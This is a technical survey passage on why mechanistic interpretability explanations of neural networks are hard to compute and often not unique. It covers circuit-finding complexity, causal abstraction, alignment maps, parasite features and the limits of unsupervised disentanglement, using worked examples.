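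A circuit is locally faithful if it matches the network on certain given inputs, and globally faithful if it matches on every possible input. A locally faithful circuit can explain very little about how the network works. For example, the network outputs 0 on (1, 1) even with both hidden units removed, so a circuit with no hidden units is locally faithful on that input.

### How hard each search is

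Adolfi and colleagues' main results are as follows. Except in the last two rows, the question sets a limit on the number of units.

| Question | On given inputs | On all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a small sufficient circuit? | NP-complete | Σ2p-complete |
| Does removing some small set of units change the output (ablation)? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does fixing some small set of units at a chosen value change the output (clamping)? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
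| Is there a small patched circuit? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a small necessary circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive every removal of up to k units from a named set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Which units respond to one list of inputs and not to another? | Polynomial time | Open |

Complete problems are the hardest in their class. NP problems have quickly checkable certificates for "yes" answers, and coNP problems have them for "no" answers. Σ2p contains problems of deciding whether there is an object that passes a quick test in every case, where the number of cases may be exponential. #P contains the problems of counting certificates, such as counting the seating plans that keep all quarrelling guests apart.

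Running a circuit once is enough to check that it is sufficient on a given input, so the circuit itself serves as the certificate. Checking that it agrees with the network on all inputs is a verification problem of the kind that Reluplex solves. A researcher looking for such a circuit therefore has to search through candidates and solve a hard verification problem for each one.

The local search is NP-complete, so researchers could translate it efficiently into a logical formula and run existing solvers on it, which often do well on problems that are hard in the worst case. The global search has no such efficient translation unless NP and Σ2p are the same class.

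The problem in the last row of the table is easy because it only requires running the network on both lists and looking at the activations. This identifies units whose activations correlate with a concept in the examples, which is much weaker than establishing what the units do.

### Why shallow networks do not help

Adolfi and colleagues' proof for local sufficient circuits starts from the clique problem. Given a list of who knows whom, are there k people who all know each other? This is NP-hard, and it turns into a question about a network with four layers:

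1. One input, set to 1.
2. One unit for each person, which copies the input.
3. One unit for each pair of acquaintances, ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the units for those two people. It is active only if the circuit includes both.
4. One output, which is 1 if at least k(k − 1)/2 of the pair units are active.

Suppose k is 4, so the output needs six active pairs, and the list contains at least six pairs. The whole network then outputs 1. A sufficient circuit of at most 12 units must include the input, the output and six pair units, which leaves room for four people. Four people form exactly six pairs, so all four must know each other. A fast method for finding small sufficient circuits would therefore find cliques just as fast.

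The network in this proof always has four layers, one input, one output and no weight larger than 1, however many people are on the list. Keeping networks shallow therefore doesn't make the search easy.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that the search for a circuit is W[1]-hard in the circuit's depth and size. Unless a widely believed conjecture is false, no method can have a running time that grows very quickly only with these quantities and modestly with the size of the network. Such a method would be practical if behaviours had small circuits. Exhaustive search is impractical even for small circuits, since trying every set of 12 units in a network of 1,000 means checking about 2 × 10^27 sets.

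The inapproximability results show that even finding a circuit slightly larger than the smallest can be hard. Under standard conjectures, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest, however large that number is, and no family of such methods can get arbitrarily close to the smallest size in percentage terms. These results do not by themselves exclude a guarantee of, say, at most twice the smallest size.

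Adolfi and colleagues also rule out randomised methods that are right with high probability on every network, and methods that are wrong on only a few networks. Here "a few" means polynomially many out of the exponentially many networks of a given size, so a method that fails on one network in a million remains possible.

### A circuit with one known breaking point

Some of these problems become easy if the researcher asks for less. Adolfi and colleagues call a sufficient circuit quasi-minimal if it contains at least one unit whose removal is known to break it, even if other units are useless. Finding such a circuit for a given input takes only polynomial time, but the circuit may be any size.

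Suppose we delete units from the whole network one at a time, in any order, until none remain. The whole network works and we assume the empty circuit fails, so some deletion must turn a working circuit into a failing one. The circuit just before that deletion is sufficient, and the deleted unit is its breaking point.

Checking after every deletion takes up to 300 tests for 300 units, while binary search takes about nine. Even for a million units, binary search would need about 20. It starts by deleting the first half of the list and testing what is left. If the remaining circuit works, there is a breaking point in the second half of the list, and if it fails, there is one in the first half. The search then splits that half in the same way. The circuit may switch between working and failing many times as units are deleted, but the search still finds a breaking point because it always keeps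 a working circuit at one end of the range and a failing one at the other.

The search may end with a smaller circuit if the researcher first deletes units with small weights or little influence on the output, but this is not guaranteed. The same approach finds quasi-minimal patched circuits.

### What greedy search finds

A widely used automated method, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, goes through a network's components and deletes each one if the behaviour changes little without it. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the NP-hard problems in general. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, and that this explains both its interesting results and its failures. The circuits it finds can contain many superfluous parts, stop matching the network on new inputs, and vary a lot with the method's settings.

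The XOR network on (1, 1) shows how much the order of deletion can matter. If the method tries h1 first, it deletes h1, because h2 alone still gives 0. It then deletes h2 as well, because the output is still 0, and returns an empty circuit. If it tries h2 first, the output rises to 2, so it keeps h2. It then deletes h1 and returns h2 alone. h2 is unnecessary once h1 is gone, but a single pass never rechecks it. This second search did pass through a quasi-minimal circuit, the one with both units, whose breaking point was h2.

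Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a toy network to distinguish four grades of minimality. The network combines the outputs of six components by XOR. Component A outputs x2, B and C both output x1, D and E both output x1 XOR x2, and F always outputs 0. B and C cancel, as do D and E, so the network outputs x2.

| Grade | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example |
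|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks it | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | A, B, C |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | B, D |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | A |

A method that tests one deletion at a time can get stuck at the circuit A, B, C, where A produces the behaviour on its own and B and C cancel each other. Removing only B or only C leaves the other uncancelled and breaks the behaviour, so both look essential even though they can be removed together. Repeating the greedy pass until no single deletion preserves the behaviour guarantees a locally minimal circuit and takes up to n² tests for n components, but it can still stop at A, B, C.

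Hadad and colleagues prove that a greedy pass finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never breaks it, a condition called monotonicity. The XOR network violates this condition when removed units are set to zero, because on input (1, 1) the empty circuit is faithful and adding h1 breaks it.

### Circuits that a verifier has checked

Most methods test whether a circuit is faithful by running it on sampled inputs. Hadad and colleagues use a network verifier instead. They join the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input, and use the verifier to try to prove that their outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance anywhere in a region around the sample inputs. A greedy search deletes a component only if the proof succeeds without it.

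They also check patching this way. The verifier covers every set of activations that the removed components could take over a region of inputs, whereas ordinary patching tests one set or a few. Certifying both kinds of faithfulness at once makes the test monotonic if the patching region contains the input region and if any mixture of activations from different inputs could also arise from a single input. The second condition is hard to meet. The XOR network fails it because h1 = 0 occurs on (0, 0) and h2 = 1 on (1, 1), but no input gives both.

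The experiments used image classifiers of the kind that appear in the annual verification competition, and a leading verifier called α,β-CROWN. The components were single units for MNIST (handwritten digits) and convolutional filters, which detect one pattern across the whole image, for the other three datasets. Each method produced 100 circuits per dataset. These are the averages for faithfulness over input regions, with removed components at zero:

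| Dataset | Sampling: components | Sampling: faithful throughout the region | Sampling: time | Verifier: components | Verifier: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

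All the circuits from the verifier were faithful throughout the region, but the method guarantees this. Most circuits from sampling were not, and fixing them took only about one to three extra components. Finding a CIFAR-10 circuit with the verifier took about 50 minutes, roughly 13,000 times as long as with sampling. For patching, the verifier took 90 minutes, and between 33% and 63% of the circuits from ordinary patching met the stricter test.

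Hadad and colleagues used blocking sets, which Adolfi and colleagues call necessary circuits, to find out how far these circuits are from the smallest possible. Every faithful circuit must include at least one component from each blocking set. If the test is monotonic, the smallest collection of components that does this for all blocking sets is a smallest faithful circuit. Using only some of the blocking sets still gives a lower bound on the smallest faithful circuit's size. With blocking sets of up to three components, they found that some of the greedy circuits met this bound, so no smaller circuit would have passed the test.

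None of this conflicts with the hardness results. The verifier may take exponential time on some networks, and the certificates cover only regions near the chosen images, though these regions contain far more images than a list of test inputs. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

Methods that work on large models give up such guarantees. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso, a method tested on models with up to 9 billion parameters. It records activations and uses linear regression to predict each component's activation from those of a few earlier components, without intervening on the network. On a benchmark where the correct circuits are known, it was about as accurate as leading intervention-based methods and much faster. But regression on recorded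 activations can only show which components vary together, and Yin and colleagues concede that methods that optimise faithfulness directly offer guarantees theirs lacks.

### Explaining a decision by its inputs

Researchers had already found similar obstacles when explaining a network's decisions by features of the input rather than its internal parts. A sufficient reason is a set of input features whose values fix the decision, whatever values the other features take. If a bank rejects everyone with an unpaid loan, "has an unpaid loan" is a sufficient reason for a rejection. A contrastive reason is a set of features that could change the decision if they had different values.

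*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) was one of the first studies of how hard such reasons are to find. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ2p-hard for neural networks and NP-hard even for decision trees, which people usually regard as easy to interpret. Finding the smallest contrastive reason is NP-hard for neural networks but takes polynomial time for decision trees. So being able to follow every step of a model doesn't guarantee a quick way to find the shortest explanation of what it did.

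Adolfi and colleagues used their methods to show that finding small sufficient reasons is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer. As with circuits, the hardness does not depend on the network being deep.

A reason for one decision must hold whatever values the other features take, so it involves many inputs. Finding one can therefore be harder than finding a circuit that is sufficient for a single input, which takes only one run to check.

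Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, found a case in which global explanations are easier to find than local ones. They relax the definition of an explanation so that the chosen features need only predict the decision with a set probability, measured over a fixed dataset. Under this definition, finding a subset-minimal explanation of a single decision by a neural network is NP-hard, but finding one for the network's decisions on average takes polynomial time.

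Adding a feature can make the explanation of a single decision worse, but averaging over the dataset restores monotonicity, so adding a feature never makes the average explanation worse. Suppose a bank approves 90% of employed applicants but only half of employed applicants under 25. For an employed 24-year-old whom it approved, "employed" predicts the decision better than "employed and under 25", so adding age makes the explanation worse. Over all applicants, such losses never outweigh the gains from splitting people into finer groups, so greedy deletion works. But because "global" here means an average over the dataset, the result gives no guarantee for inputs outside it.

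Reproducing a system's decisions on all possible inputs can require considerably more input variables than reproducing them on a dataset. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) examines which variables can be dropped from a fixed system without changing any of its decisions. Checking that a single variable is unnecessary is coNP-complete when the system is a compact circuit of logic gates, even if it chooses between only two actions. In one example, a classifier reads a handwritten digit as 16 blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce its decisions on 510 held-out inputs, but 15 were needed for all 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs. For each of the four additional blocks, Simas found two inputs that match on the original eleven blocks but receive different classifications.

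Simas could determine which blocks are necessary without trying every combination, because the classifier is a decision tree. Each leaf covers a simple box of input values, and comparing the boxes is enough. This global question is manageable for decision trees, even though the shortest reason for a single decision is hard to find.

### Whether trained networks are easier

An obvious objection to Adolfi and colleagues' results is that nobody trains a network to encode a clique problem, and trained networks might have structure that makes their circuits easy to find. For example, if a network performs the same computation in many places, a simple search is more likely to find a working circuit. Adolfi and colleagues agree that this is possible in principle, but argue that the evidence so far is against it. They cite studies in which circuit-finding methods disagreed with each other, or found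 circuits that failed on new inputs or affected behaviour less than expected.

This is limited evidence that the problem is hard, because a method can do badly on an easy problem, and a circuit chosen to match a few prompts may fail on others because nobody required it to work there. The certified circuits that met the lower bound suggest that the problem can be easier, since a greedy search found the smallest possible circuits in ordinary trained networks. But those networks were image classifiers that a verifier could handle, and it's unclear whether a greedy search would do as well on a language model.

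Adolfi and colleagues recommend identifying the helpful structure, if it exists, and designing algorithms around it. For example, they point out that if a given set of units is small, one can check whether the network's output on a particular input survives the removal of any combination of them by trying every subset. For 20 units this takes about a million runs, however large the rest of the network is.

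## Whether a mechanistic explanation is unique

Two researchers could apply the same tests to the same network and find different circuits that reproduce the same behaviour, or find the same circuit but interpret its units as carrying out different algorithms. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux and colleagues similarly call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the field's criteria for a given behaviour and level of detail.

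Two explanations conflict here if they name different algorithms for the same behaviour or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A coarse description and a finer one don't conflict, because both can be right.

### Counting the explanations of small networks

Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations in an XOR network with two hidden layers of three units each. They searched the network using both of the field's main strategies.

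One strategy starts with the circuit. Running every subset of the units and connections as a network in its own right revealed 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. The next step was to try to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, by choosing a threshold between activations that mean 0 and activations that mean 1. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543.

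The other strategy starts with the algorithm. The researchers took two formulas for XOR and looked for units whose activations could represent the formulas' intermediate steps. They found 159 ways to assign the steps to units that perfectly passed a patching test, including some for each formula.

They list 24 readings of one circuit from another XOR network, which helps explain these numbers. Two units in the circuit's first layer each become less active as more inputs are 1. With a low threshold, such a unit computes NAND, which is 0 only if both inputs are 1. With a high threshold, it computes NOR, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0. Either unit can be read as the NAND gate if the other is read as the NOR gate. A unit in the next layer is also ambiguous, since it repeats NAND with one threshold and already computes XOR with another.

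Some of these readings differ only in how a gate responds to inputs it never receives. For example, NOR is never 1 when NAND is 0, so a gate's response to that combination is arbitrary, but each possible response counts as a separate reading. Merging such readings reduces the 24 to six. The published totals therefore overstate the number of real alternatives, but the explanation still isn't unique.

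Wider networks have more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

Training a network on several tasks at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations per task fell as the number of logic gates it was trained on rose from one to four, and didn't change significantly after that. Perhaps a network with less spare capacity has fewer alternative explanations. Large language models perform many tasks with the same units, but they are also much wider, so it's unclear which effect would be stronger.

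They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and searched its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, it can continue into each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209.

Méloux and colleagues report that preferring simpler explanations did not narrow them to one in their experiments. They also question whether an explanation should be dismissed for having one more unit than an entirely different one. Finding the smallest circuit is also NP-hard in general.

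### Swapping internal states

The test that the 159 placements passed comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. The algorithm must predict the network's ordinary outputs and how they change when someone alters the network's internal states. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses the theory to describe many interpretability methods in the same terms, from patching to sparse autoencoders.

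Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task from psychology. A person or animal sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs match or both differ. With four inputs that are each 0 or 1, an algorithm for this is:

1. Set B1 to 1 if x1 = x2, and to 0 otherwise.
2. Set B2 to 1 if x3 = x4, and to 0 otherwise.
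3. Answer "yes" if B1 = B2, and "no" otherwise.

This network, a simplified version of one that they built by hand, does the same task. An output of 0 means "yes".

a = ReLU(x1 − x2), b = ReLU(x2 − x1)
c = ReLU(x3 − x4), d = ReLU(x4 − x3)
y = ReLU(a + b − c − d) + ReLU(c + d − a − b)

The hypothesis is that a and b together represent B1, with B1 = 1 when both are zero. An interchange intervention tests this by patching an internal state from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. Let the source be (1, 0, 0, 0) and the base (1, 1, 0, 0), for which the normal answer is "yes".

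1. In the algorithm, the source gives B1 = 0. Copying this into the run on the base, where B2 = 1, changes the answer to "no".
2. In the network, the source gives a = 1 and b = 0. Copying these into the run on the base, where c and d are 0, gives y = 1, which also means "no".

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. The 16 possible inputs give 256 pairs of base and source, and all of them match, so the IIA is 100%. If a alone stood for B1, only 168 would match, or about 66%. For example, the source (0, 1, 0, 0) gives a = 0, so copying a into the base changes nothing.

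Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Suppose one unit holds p + q and another holds p − q. Swapping either unit changes both p and q. But half the sum of the two units is p and half the difference is q, so a researcher can swap p alone in these new coordinates. A function that translates activations into such coordinates is called an alignment map, a term unrelated to aligning AI with human values. The map must be invertible because, after swapping a coordinate, the researcher has to translate the activations back before the network can continue.

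Geiger and colleagues report that an earlier study could not match B1 and B2 to separate groups of units in a network trained on the pairs task, but could match them after rotating the coordinates. That study used distributed alignment search, which trains the map itself until swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts.

A flexible map can perform part of the algorithm itself. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes B1, separately computes the final answer from all four inputs, and outputs that answer. It never stores B2. But if "yes" is written as 1, B2 is 1 exactly when B1 and the answer are equal, so a map can translate the pair "B1, answer" into "B1, B2". When the map translates back, it performs the algorithm's last step by computing the answer from B1 and B2. Every swap therefore has the predicted effect, and the circuit passes the test. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve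 Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that perfect agreement also doesn't establish where a network represents each variable. Establishing that also requires each variable to have its own group of units.

### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far this can go. If the alignment map in each layer may be any invertible function, then every algorithm for a task passes the test on every network that meets five conditions:

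- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer (input-injectivity).
- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer (output-surjectivity).
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
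- The network solves the task.

Input-injectivity means every layer keeps all the information about the input. The network for the pairs task lacks this property because a and b are both zero whether the first pair is (0, 0) or (1, 1), so no map could recover x1 from that layer. But Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely have it, if one ignores rounding.

The main idea of the proof can be shown with one layer that has two coordinates. Because the inputs are countable, the map can give each input a code in which each coordinate alone identifies the input. For example, "cat" could have the code (1, 1) and "dog" the code (2, 2). The first coordinate can then stand for any variable in the algorithm, because it identifies the input, and the input determines the variable's value.

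Swapping the first coordinate from "dog" into a run on "cat" gives (2, 1), which is not the code of any input, so the map may translate it back into any unused activations. The code identifies both the source and the base, which together determine the algorithm's prediction for the swap. By output-surjectivity, some activations make the network give that answer, and the map sends (2, 1) to them. Enough such activations exist for every swapped code to have its own, so the map stays invertible. The full proof repeats this layer by layer and uses the spare units to keep track of earlier variables.

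The map is then a vast lookup table that contains the algorithm. The network contributes only different activations for different inputs and some way to produce each answer.

Nobody could train a lookup table covering every possible input, so Sutter and colleagues tested maps of practical size, which were small invertible neural networks. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", where the right answer is "Ann". The proposed algorithm has a single internal variable, which records which person is giving.

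Only the larger models learned the task, but the maps reached 100% IIA on models of every size with random weights. The random models had learned nothing, so they could not have been implementing the algorithm. The theorem doesn't cover them because they don't solve the task, but the same technique still works for swaps between different inputs.

On the pairs task, linear maps gave a much lower IIA in a trained network's third layer than in earlier layers, but non-linear maps gave nearly perfect IIA in every layer. The apparent evidence about where the network computes B1 and B2 therefore depends on the type of map. With non-linear maps, IIA was over 80% even in a network with random weights.

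One algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the information was present but the maps were too small to use it. In the sentence task, a map trained on some names had a low IIA on sentences with other names, so it had at least partly memorised its training data.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A test that allows only linear maps assumes that networks encode variables linearly, and if they don't, it can miss an algorithm that a network implements. If the test allows any map, almost every algorithm passes, which makes the test nearly worthless.

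Researchers disagree about how much the linear restriction misses. Sutter and colleagues see strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe one case, a small recurrent network that stores a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length. But in 2025 they knew of no pretrained language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly.

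### False features from linear maps

Linear maps can also produce misleading explanations. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can combine two unrelated directions in a network into one apparent feature. Suppose that g records the gender of a sentence's subject, −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine, and that n controls the verb, which is singular if n is negative and plural if n is positive. The model never uses g to choose the verb, and n is −1 for every singular subject. An invertible linear map takes g and n to the new coordinates u = g and v = n − g.

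Suppose we copy u from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man, where v is 0. This changes u from −1 to 1. Translating back gives n = u + v = 1, so the verb becomes plural. The opposite swap gives n = −3, and the verb stays singular. Both results fit the false rule that men take singular verbs and women take plural ones.

Sutter and colleagues found such a feature, which they call a parasite feature, in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They also proved that linear maps can always produce one if the two directions separate the inputs and the outputs cleanly enough, and that rotations can do so under stricter conditions.

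The paper's other example is easier to believe than the gender rule. To add 27 and 64, one carries a 1 from the ones column to the tens column. In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers correctly 99.1% of the time, the researchers found a feature that seems to control this carry. Replacing the feature's value with its value from a sum without a carry changes the model's answer from 91 to 81. But when they removed the two-dimensional space containing the feature, the model still got 98.8% of sums right. This is strong evidence, though not proof, that the model hardly needs that space for addition, since models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. A benchmark for interpretability methods had already proposed the carry as a variable that models might use, so a researcher who checked only the swaps could easily have accepted this explanation.

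### Whether there has to be a single explanation

One reply is that a mechanistic explanation need not be unique. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption that each network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists study the same animal as a set of organs, cells or molecules, and none of these is the one correct level. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar view and point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but make the same predictions.

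This works well if all the candidate explanations correctly answer the questions someone has. But Méloux and colleagues found conflicts within a single level of detail, so the comparison with organs and cells doesn't apply to their results. Explanations that agree on every tested input may also disagree on others. For example, two explanations that place a unit's threshold differently can agree whenever the inputs are 0 or 1 but make different predictions for an input of 0.5. Anyone who uses an explanation to predict untested cases therefore needs a way to choose among the candidates.

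Another reply is that uniqueness might be recovered by preferring simple maps that generalise. In the 2025 experiments, the largest Pythia model began to solve the sentence task after about 3,000 training steps. A complex map had nearly perfect IIA at every stage, even before training, but simpler maps reached that level only as training proceeded. The IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's performance. If a simple map works only after a model has learned a task, that is some evidence that training created the structure the map captures.

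Geiger and colleagues also recommend tying claims about algorithms to generalisation and prediction. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem decades earlier. They argued that if "running a program" is defined loosely enough, almost any physical object runs almost any program.

This reply makes the test much more informative, but the test still doesn't single out one explanation. There is no agreed rule for how much complexity a given level of accuracy justifies. Researchers had the same argument about probes, small classifiers that read a property from a network's activations, and according to Sutter and colleagues, the argument was never settled. Linear maps also sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so even a simple map may supply something the model lacks. The parasite features, too, came from simple maps that worked on held-out examples.

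Stricter criteria could exclude more of the rival explanations. According to Geiger and colleagues, part of a system represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property. The carry feature meets the first condition but, judging by the removal experiment, not the second. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to justify leaving out any component. Neither group shows that such conditions would leave only one explanation.

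### Comparing networks without naming their algorithms

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) accept that a network can have many explanations and ask instead whether two networks share one, a question that can have a definite answer even when nobody knows what algorithm either network implements. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

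The method makes variants of each of the two networks by altering components outside the relevant circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then tests whether two variants of the same network are more similar than one variant from each network. Two variants are similar if a linear function can convert the activations of one into those of the other with little error. If the networks share an interpretation, the same-network pair should be more similar about half the time, and the score is 1. If the same-network pair is always more similar, the score is 0.

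Sun and Toneva first tested this on a case where they knew the answer. They wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 transformers for each algorithm. Pairs of transformers with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs that combined a sorting algorithm with a counting one averaged 0.01.

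They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on a version of the sentence task. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that would be too expensive to interpret directly.

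The method doesn't entirely avoid the earlier problems. To make variants of the language models, Sun and Toneva had to know which components lay outside the circuit, and they took this from those same earlier studies. Their measure of similarity is linear, so it may miss what two networks share if they encode it non-linearly. Equivalence also depends on which alignment maps one allows. If one allows every map, almost any network implements almost any algorithm, and nearly all interpretations become equivalent.

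## Why data alone cannot separate the underlying factors

Alignment maps test an algorithm that someone has already proposed. Often nobody has proposed one, and researchers hope to discover the variables from the data. Suppose we have pictures of toy blocks that differ only in shape and colour. Each picture has thousands of pixels, but these two factors account for all the variation. A representation of the pictures is disentangled if it recovers the factors as separate variables, so that repainting a block changes only one variable. This is the usual idea of disentanglement, though researchers have no agreed definition. Learning is unsupervised if the method receives only the pictures, without labels for shape or colour.

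### Two Gaussian factors

The simplest failure needs only two factors, s1 and s2, that are independent and have standard Gaussian distributions (bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

u = (s1 + s2)/√2
v = (s2 − s1)/√2

The probability density at any point depends only on s1² + s2², the squared distance from the origin. Rotation doesn't change distances, so u² + v² equals s1² + s2², and u and v are also independent standard Gaussians. A plot of the data is a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. Even with unlimited data, nobody could tell whether s1 and s2 or u and v were the original factors. Yet the two descriptions assign different values to almost every point. For example, the point with s1 = 1 and s2 = 1 has u ≈ 1.41 and v = 0.

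*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) also explains the problem by counting. Apart from its means, a Gaussian distribution is determined by its variances and covariances. Ten variables have 55 of these, which is too few to determine the 100 unknown entries of a matrix that mixes ten factors into ten variables.

### Linear mixtures of other distributions

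Now let s1 and s2 be fair coin flips that give −1 or 1. The four possible points are the corners of a square. After the rotation, (u, v) is (1.41, 0), (−1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) or (0, −1.41). u and v are still uncorrelated but no longer independent, because v must be 0 whenever u is 1.41. Someone looking for independent factors can therefore reject u and v.

One can recover independent factors from a linear mixture if at most one of them is Gaussian. Their order, sign and scale remain unknown, but this is usually harmless. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) traces this general result to the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which states that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian.

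Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this result to separate mixed signals. A sum of independent variables tends to be more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so ICA looks for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian.

### Nonlinear mixtures

Pixel values depend nonlinearly on factors such as shape and colour, so separating these factors in pictures requires a nonlinear version of independent component analysis. But if the mixing can be any smooth, invertible function, assuming that the original factors are independent is no longer enough to identify them, whatever their distributions. Hyvärinen and colleagues credit the basic construction behind this result to Darmois, who published it in 1952.

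Given data on people's heights and weights, we can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. These percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so they are independent of height. Height and percentile together also determine weight, so they describe the data completely. But we could equally start with weight divided by height, and then use each person's height percentile among people with the same ratio. This gives a different pair of independent factors, and we could start with countless other combinations. Hyvärinen and Pajunen published a slightly more general construction in 1999. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that the method produces independent factors even if the original ones were not independent.

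Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version that directly concerns disentanglement. Take any two or more independent factors that vary continuously. There are infinitely many invertible functions that turn them into new factors with exactly the same joint distribution, where every new factor depends on every old one. The proof reuses the rotation:

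1. Replace each factor with its percentile, written as a number between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile into the standard Gaussian value at that percentile.
3. Rotate the resulting Gaussians so that each new one mixes all the old ones. This leaves their joint distribution unchanged.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1 to restore the original distributions.

Suppose that a block's size and hue are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the rotation is 45 degrees, the steps together turn the point (0.50, 0.84) into (0.76, 0.76). Increasing only the size, to 0.84, moves the new point to (0.92, 0.50), so both new factors change. As the coin flips showed, a rotation alone would be detectable if the factors weren't Gaussian. Steps 1, 2 and 4 hide the rotation by bending the axes, which linear mixing can't do.

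A model that generates pictures from size and hue therefore has a counterpart that generates exactly the same pictures, equally often, from the entangled factors. An unsupervised method receives only the pictures, so it must return the same representation in both cases, and that representation is entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets of factors. Locatello and colleagues concluded that disentanglement needs assumptions about both the model and the data, and that researchers should state them. They did not conclude that it is hopeless in practice.

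### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues also tested the six leading methods of the time, all versions of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Each version adds a penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. The researchers trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images, using six penalty strengths for each method and 50 random seeds for each combination. The seed sets the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. The researchers knew the true factors, so they could score every model on six measures of disentanglement.

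On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. Because of the seed, runs with a poor setting often scored higher than runs with a good one.

This matters more because researchers found no reliable way to recognise the lucky runs without labels. Reconstruction error and similar quantities were poor guides. Settings chosen because they had worked on another dataset matched or beat a random choice in only 59% of trials, even when disentanglement was measured the same way.

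These results concern particular VAEs and simple images, and newer methods may do better. They also can't show that the failures came from the limit described by the theorem, since a method can be unreliable for many reasons.

### Assumptions that separate the factors

One remedy is side information, such as a label or the time of each observation. In the Gaussian example, suppose each point is labeled "day" or "night", and s1 has variance 1 by day and 4 by night, while s2 always has variance 1. The cloud is round by day, but at night it is stretched along the s1 axis, and u and v have a correlation of −0.6. If the true factors are independent both by day and by night, they can't be u and v.

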